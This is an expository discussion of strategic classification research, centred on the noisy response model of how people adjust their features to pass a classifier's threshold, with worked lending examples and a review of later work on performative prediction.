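When a fifth of the simulated people were rational, its lead shrank to between 4 and 9 percentage points. When all of them were rational, each classifier did better on three datasets, and the difference was never much more than 3 points.

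The gains are large partly because the biased people followed prospect theory with parameters close to those the second classifier was designed for. The results on data from human subjects are more informative, and there accuracy rose from 68.4% to 79.8% for hiring and from 71.9% to 78.3% for medical treatment.

Overshooting alone does no harm to a threshold rule, so under-defense only seems to contradict Proposition 3. Someone who moves to 0.75 when the threshold is 0.7 gets the same decision as someone who stops at 0.7. The same is true of a linear rule with several features if the person only goes further in the same direction. Lv and colleagues' theorem on under-defense cannot apply to these cases because it requires overshooting to change many decisions. With the linear classifiers in their experiments, extra wrong acceptances must come from people who cross the boundary when a rational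 person would not have moved.

In the worked example, those would be people who start below 0.5 and spend more than 1 to reach 0.7. Prospect theory allows this, because people may overestimate a small chance of success, or may already expect acceptance and feel rejection as a loss. If every applicant were willing to spend 1.5, they could each move up by 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 would then admit everyone who starts at 0.4 or above, with an error of 26%, and the best threshold would be 0.8. The expenditure constraint rules this out by assumption.

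Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the lender estimates the value of acceptance. If it uses what applicants are willing to spend, it will get 1.5, the constraint will hold, and the standard model will give 0.8. If it uses the terms of the loan, it may get 1, and applicants who want the loan more than those terms justify will get past a threshold that was meant to be as strict as anyone could need.

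## The noisy response model and its place in later research

To replace the standard model, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt begin with the widest possible choice of models. They assign each person a response type, a rule that specifies which features the person would end up with under each possible classifier. Non-strategic people have one type, and people who follow the standard model have another. People with the same features can have different types, so a population can mix types in any proportion. The types describe people's behaviour but not their motives, because behaviour is easier to observe.

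This framework allows almost any distribution map. Proposition 5 requires only that no single feature value has positive probability in the original distribution and that the share of positive labels stays the same. The proof needs just two response types, one for each label. With a single score, the person at the tenth percentile of original scores among future repayers moves to the tenth percentile of that group's new scores. The same rule applies at every other percentile and among future defaulters. With several features, the proof uses a theorem from measure theory to match original features to new ones.

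A model can fit population data well even if some of the people in it go to great lengths to lower their own scores. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model describes individuals correctly, and to be useful it must restrict the types of people it allows. Jagadeesan and colleagues use the two restrictions described earlier, aggregate smoothness and a limit on how much effort people will put into changing their features.

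The spending limit also reduces what a designer has to find out, because people too far from every plausible threshold cannot affect which one is best. Suppose a designer can ask how someone with a given score would respond to a given threshold. By Proposition 9, if responses vary smoothly with the threshold, the number of questions that guarantees a near-optimal choice grows with the square of the share of people within reach. The limit doesn't reduce this number in the worked example, because the paper's general bounds cover every score. If moving cost four times as much, only applicants between 0.3 and 0.7, who make up 40% of the total, would matter, and the designer would need 16% as many questions.

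### Noise in the target

The model they chose from this space is noisy response. Each person responds optimally, but to a slightly wrong classifier. Someone with features x picks the x′ that maximises

γ f_{θ+η}(x′) − c(x, x′),

where η is a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the classifier has several parameters, each gets its own error.

An applicant starts at 0.35, and the lender's threshold is 0.5. If she aims for 0.45, her cost is 0.5 and the lender still rejects her. If she aims for 0.53, her cost is 0.9, and she slightly exceeds the threshold and gets the loan. If she believes she needs 0.6, she does not try, because the cost would be 1.25.

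The idea comes from smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed to explain why some algorithms work well in practice despite poor worst-case performance. The inputs that cause this poor performance are often so specific that a small random change removes the problem. The cluster of people at the threshold is similarly fragile, because it forms only if everyone aims at exactly the same point.

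Adding noise to people's final scores would also spread out the pile, but it would break the spending limit. An applicant for whom reaching 0.5 is barely worth the cost might land at 0.55 and spend more than the loan is worth to her. When the error is in the target, she compares the cost with the benefit after the error has occurred, so she never overspends.

Noisy response resembles models in which people cannot see the classifier. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, and Yahav Bechavod and colleagues, in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, studied that situation in 2021. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt instead claim that people respond imperfectly even to a rule they can read, as the Kenyan participants did. People can err because the rule is hard to interpret or because they have poor control over their own scores. Later authors have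 not always distinguished the two ideas. For example, *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, from 2024, groups the paper with Bechavod's as work on people who have partial or noisy information about the model.

### What the noise smooths out

Two groups of people end up at a given score. Some started there and stayed, either because they think they have already passed or because they think the threshold is out of reach. Others started lower, but close enough to reach the score, and moved up to it because they believe it is the threshold. The density at that score is the sum of the two groups' densities, each of which varies continuously with the score and the threshold, so noisy response satisfies aggregate smoothness (Proposition 10).

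In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the density is 1 everywhere before anyone responds. Under noisy response, a dip to about 0.61 near 0.32 replaces the standard model's gap, and a rise to about 1.40 near 0.55 replaces its pile. Noisy response therefore still predicts a hump near the threshold, which researchers could look for in real scores. The paper does not fit the model to any of its datasets.

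Lemma 11 shows that moving the threshold from θ to θ′ changes the population by at most |θ − θ′|/(2σ) in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. People's responses depend only on their original features and the threshold they perceive, so the distribution of responses cannot change by more than the distribution of perceived thresholds does. With σ = 0.1, raising the threshold by 0.01 changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points. Under the standard model, the same change moves everyone clustered at the old threshold to a new point.

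Retraining is therefore much more stable. With σ = 0.1, a lender that starts with a threshold of 0.5 moves to 0.550, then to 0.559, and settles at 0.560. If 10% of applicants are non-strategic, the threshold settles at about 0.556, whereas the same 10% caused an endless cycle under the standard model. The paper's simulations also show much smaller oscillations. When everyone is strategic, the stable threshold is lower than the lowest stable threshold under the standard model.

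None of the theorems proves that retraining converges when each decision counts as right or wrong. For smooth, strongly convex measures of error, convergence does not follow from Lemma 11 quite as readily as Jagadeesan and colleagues say, because the convergence theorem also requires the population to shift slowly enough, and the lemma's bound on that shift grows as σ shrinks.

### The best threshold when people are imprecise

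Noisy response meets both conditions of Proposition 3. Someone with a negative error always aims too low and gets in only if her original score was high enough, while someone with a positive error gets in whenever she can reach the point she aims for. Lowering the threshold hurts neither of them, so the best threshold is never above the standard model's.

Corollary 12 strengthens this result by showing that the threshold and the social burden are both strictly lower if there is one feature and cost is proportional to distance. In the worked example, everyone who could reach a threshold of 0.7 has at least an even chance of repaying, but some of them fall short of it. If the threshold is slightly lower, more of these people reach it, and the only people newly able to reach it are those near 0.5, who are about as likely to repay as to default.

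The error formula in the proof gives exact numbers for the worked example, which the paper does not contain. An applicant below the threshold gets in if her error is positive and she can still afford her target. If she could afford to go u beyond the threshold, the probability of this is Φ(u/σ) − ½, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Minimising the lender's error gives

θ = ½ + ∫₀^0.2 [Φ(u/σ) − ½] du.

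| Applicants' behaviour | Best threshold | Lender's error | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 0.500 | 25.0% | 0.21 |
| Noisy response, σ = 0.2 | 0.537 | 25.4% | 0.26 |
| Noisy response, σ = 0.1 | 0.561 | 25.5% | 0.29 |
| Noisy response, σ = 0.05 | 0.580 | 25.7% | 0.33 |
| Noisy response, σ close to 0 | 0.600 | 26.0% | 0.36 |
| Standard model | 0.700 | 25.0% | 0.57 |

As the noise disappears, the best threshold approaches 0.6, not the 0.7 one might expect. However small σ is, half of those who try to reach the threshold aim slightly too low and are rejected. For the lender, this is the same as if they were non-strategic, so the limit matches the earlier result for a population in which half never game.

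Jagadeesan and colleagues write that noisy response can approximate the standard model's population "to arbitrary accuracy" as σ shrinks. This is true if one measures the distance between the two populations by how far people's scores would have to move to turn one into the other. It is false in total variation distance, which stays at 0.2 or more because the standard model puts 20% of applicants on a single point and noisy response puts nobody there. The paper's introduction also presents the standard model as the limiting case in a sentence about optimal thresholds, but the limit does not hold for those thresholds.

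The paper's own simulation has the same gap. Half of its 100,000 people have positive labels and scores centred on 1, and the other half have negative labels and scores centred on 0. With the cost function of Corollary 12, the best threshold is 0.5 if nobody games and 1.5 under the standard model. In the limit of vanishing noise it is 1, halfway between the two. The plot marks noise levels from 0.1 to 0.6, which do not reach that limit, but the authors describe the thresholds as significantly lower than the standard model's. They also found that the threshold and the burden fall as σ grows.

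The limit of 0.6 depends on the model's questionable assumption that people are unaware of their own errors. An applicant who knew that her estimate might be slightly off would aim a little higher to be safe. With small errors, a small margin would make success nearly certain, and the best threshold would then approach 0.7 rather than 0.6. Game-theoretic models of incomplete information usually let people take their uncertainty into account. Whether real applicants leave a margin is an empirical question that matters more here than the exact size of σ.

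The lower burden also doesn't reflect how much spending is wasted. With very small noise and a threshold of 0.6, applicants who start between 0.4 and 0.6 spend 0.5 on average, and half of them are still rejected. Total spending is the same as under the standard model with a threshold of 0.7, but half of it now comes from applicants who are rejected.

### Estimating σ

Under noisy response, predicting how a population will respond to a classifier requires estimating σ and the cost function. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest surveying a random sample of people about how they perceive the classifier and calculating σ from the spread of their answers. They point to the Kenyan experiment for estimating costs. A lender could then choose a threshold without first trying bad ones on real applicants.

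A survey would capture only part of the error, though. It can show that people misunderstand a rule, while σ is also meant to cover people who understand the rule but cannot hit the score they want. A student may know the pass mark and still have little idea whether another week of study will be enough.

Corollary 14 limits the damage from a wrong estimate. If the true value is σ, the estimate is σ̃ and there are m features, the lender's error exceeds the best achievable by at most

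√( m |σ² − σ̃²| / min(σ², σ̃²) ).

This guarantee is very weak. With one feature and an estimate 10% too high, it allows about 46 extra percentage points of error, even though a lender that rejected everyone would have an error of only 50%. To guarantee at most one extra point, the lender would have to know σ to within 0.005%. The guarantee is weak partly because one step in the proof is loose. Using the exact distance between the two normal distributions reduces the 46 points to about 9.

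The actual loss in the worked example is tiny. If σ is 0.1 and the lender believes it is 0.11, its threshold is off by about 0.003 and its error rises by about a thousandth of a percentage point. An estimate of 0.2 raises the error by 0.06 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for assuming the standard model. So a rough survey might well be good enough, although the corollary does not show this.

### The authors' later work

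In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022), Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, working with Zrnic, took up the case in which the designer has no model of behaviour at all. Their algorithm learns by deploying classifiers and observing the results. It is designed to keep regret (the total excess error over all deployments) low, since real people are subject to every classifier it tries.

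The algorithm uses the fact that deploying a classifier reveals the whole population's response as well as the classifier's error. The designer can calculate how any other classifier would perform on those data, then add an allowance for how much the population might shift if that classifier were deployed. If even the most optimistic estimate for a classifier is worse than the measured performance of one already tried, the designer can discard it without deploying it.

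In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of performative prediction, the method's allowance requires a measure of error that changes little when someone's data changes little. Counting decisions as right or wrong doesn't meet this requirement, because a small change in data near the threshold can flip a decision. Lemma 11 could fill this gap, because under noisy response the error of a fixed classifier changes by at most |θ − θ′|/(2σ) when the population's response shifts.

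In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner then studied the power of the firm that deploys the classifier, defined as the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause through its available actions. In the worked example, starting from the original scores, a single threshold moves a fifth of applicants by 0.1 on average, so the average change across all applicants is 0.02. A lender that could set a separate threshold for each applicant could move almost everyone by nearly 0.2.

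They studied how their measure of power relates to competition using a simple model of rational participants, much like the one they had criticised a year earlier. In it, a monopoly has the most power because participants will spend up to the full value of its service. Outside options reduce its power, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none. The choice of model is less inconsistent with their earlier criticism than it looks, because the definition of power assumes nothing about motives and an investigator can estimate power from experiments. The monopoly result also relies mainly on the limit to what people will spend, and noisy response has the same limit.

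Hardt and Mendler-Dünner first published their survey in 2023 and revised it in 2025. In it, they repeat the three criticisms of the standard model and discuss noisy response in a single sentence, crediting it with more robust conclusions about stability and less conservative optimal rules. They call finding the right connection between models of individuals and the population-level objective "a major open challenge".

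### Wrong models that still help

Any model simple enough to estimate will be somewhat wrong. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) asked when a designer should use such a model anyway. Their procedure fits a possibly incorrect model of the population's response, then picks the classifier that would be best if the model were true. They showed that this can do far better than methods that assume no structure, as long as the model is not too wrong.

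Part of the excess error comes from flaws in the model and remains however much data is collected. The rest, the statistical error, comes from limited data and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. According to the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the method that learns from deployments avoids the error caused by a flawed model but learns much more slowly when a classifier has many parameters. At the rates they give, halving the statistical error takes four times as much data with a model and, for a classifier with ten parameters, about 2,000 times as much without one.

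In the worked example, wrongly assuming noisy response can do little harm. Suppose half the applicants never game and the other half game perfectly, so noisy response describes neither group. A lender that assumes noisy response with σ = 0.1 sets its threshold at 0.561 instead of 0.6 and loses about 0.15 percentage points. If everyone games perfectly, the same assumption leads to a loss of 1.9 points, as much as the lender loses by assuming the standard model when people respond noisily.

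*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds how far the chosen classifier itself can be from the true optimum. The bound requires, among other things, that either the true error or the error the model predicts be strongly convex in the classifier's parameters. The lender's error in the example meets this condition, but the error often won't meet it with hard yes-or-no decisions and other score distributions.

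### How other researchers have used it

Recent papers tend to cite noisy response as a reason to stop assuming perfect responses, but then use a different model. Ebrahimi et al. and Lv et al., for instance, study systematic biases, which noisy response doesn't capture because its errors are centred on zero.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, list noisy response among the alternatives to best response, alongside people who adjust gradually and people who plan ahead. In their own model, applicants cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students might rely on previous years' admission cutoffs. They count the mistakes a decision-maker makes in the worst case as applicants arrive one at a time. Hiding the classifier can multiply that number by a factor that grows with the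 length of people's memories. If each classifier counts for 90% as much as the one that came after it, the factor can be about ten.

Shao and colleagues show in an intermediate result that if people who cannot gain acceptance may move anyway, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor equal to the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features. Under noisy response, applicants who aim too low move in this way. In the worked example the lender loses at most one percentage point to their errors, but that lender knows the distribution of original scores and the size of the errors. A decision-maker who has to learn from altered features alone may find imprecise people much harder to classify.
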